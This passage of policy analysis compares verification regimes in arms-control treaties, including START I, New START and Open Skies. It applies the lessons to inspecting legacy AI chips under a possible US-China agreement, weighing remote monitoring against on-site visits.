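Andersson Sundén and colleagues compared 99 ways of checking compliance in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other in 95 per cent of cases. Multilateral treaties used an international body in 47 per cent of cases, about ten times the bilateral rate. All ten promises not to interfere with the other side's satellites and sensors and all seven bans on concealment were in bilateral treaties. A legacy tier between the United States and China could therefore follow START I and let each side send its own inspectors. A tier that also included the Emirates, Malaysia and others would need something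 closer to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

The study also found that international bodies used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states did when inspecting each other. It recommends remote monitoring as the main check for AI, with visits as a backup. That makes sense for new chips whose identity can be proven. For chips whose signatures a state may be able to forge, visits should be the main check, and remote readings should help inspectors decide where to go. The study's concern that rules for inspecting AI will be outdated within months applies less to old hardware, because an H100's serial number and socket will not change. However, the rules will still need updating as the number of missing chips that inspectors need to catch changes.

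Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on the strength of their verification, with extra weight for the number of mechanisms and the depth of access:

| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I | 58.69 |
| New START | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal of 2015 | 48.82 |
| Open Skies (observation flights) | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |

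Treaties on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, with large exceptions that the study attributes more to the politics of each negotiation than to the danger of the weapons. The three highest-scoring treaties were between Washington and Moscow, and both sides had the incentive and ability to demand strict checks. China and the United States hold very unequal stocks of chips, so they may find it harder to agree on equal access.

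The scores measure the rules that negotiators wrote, so New START's 56.84 does not reflect the years when nobody visited a base. It is close to START I's score even though New START lost monitoring at the factory gate and ten inspection visits a year. Wan and colleagues conclude that access and the events that trigger an inspection matter most, because they determine whether checks can work when cheating is most likely. For a legacy tier, inspections should follow a fixed schedule. Inspectors would draw a sample every quarter without having to accuse anyone, and the halls would shut down if the owner kept them out for longer than the agreed limit.
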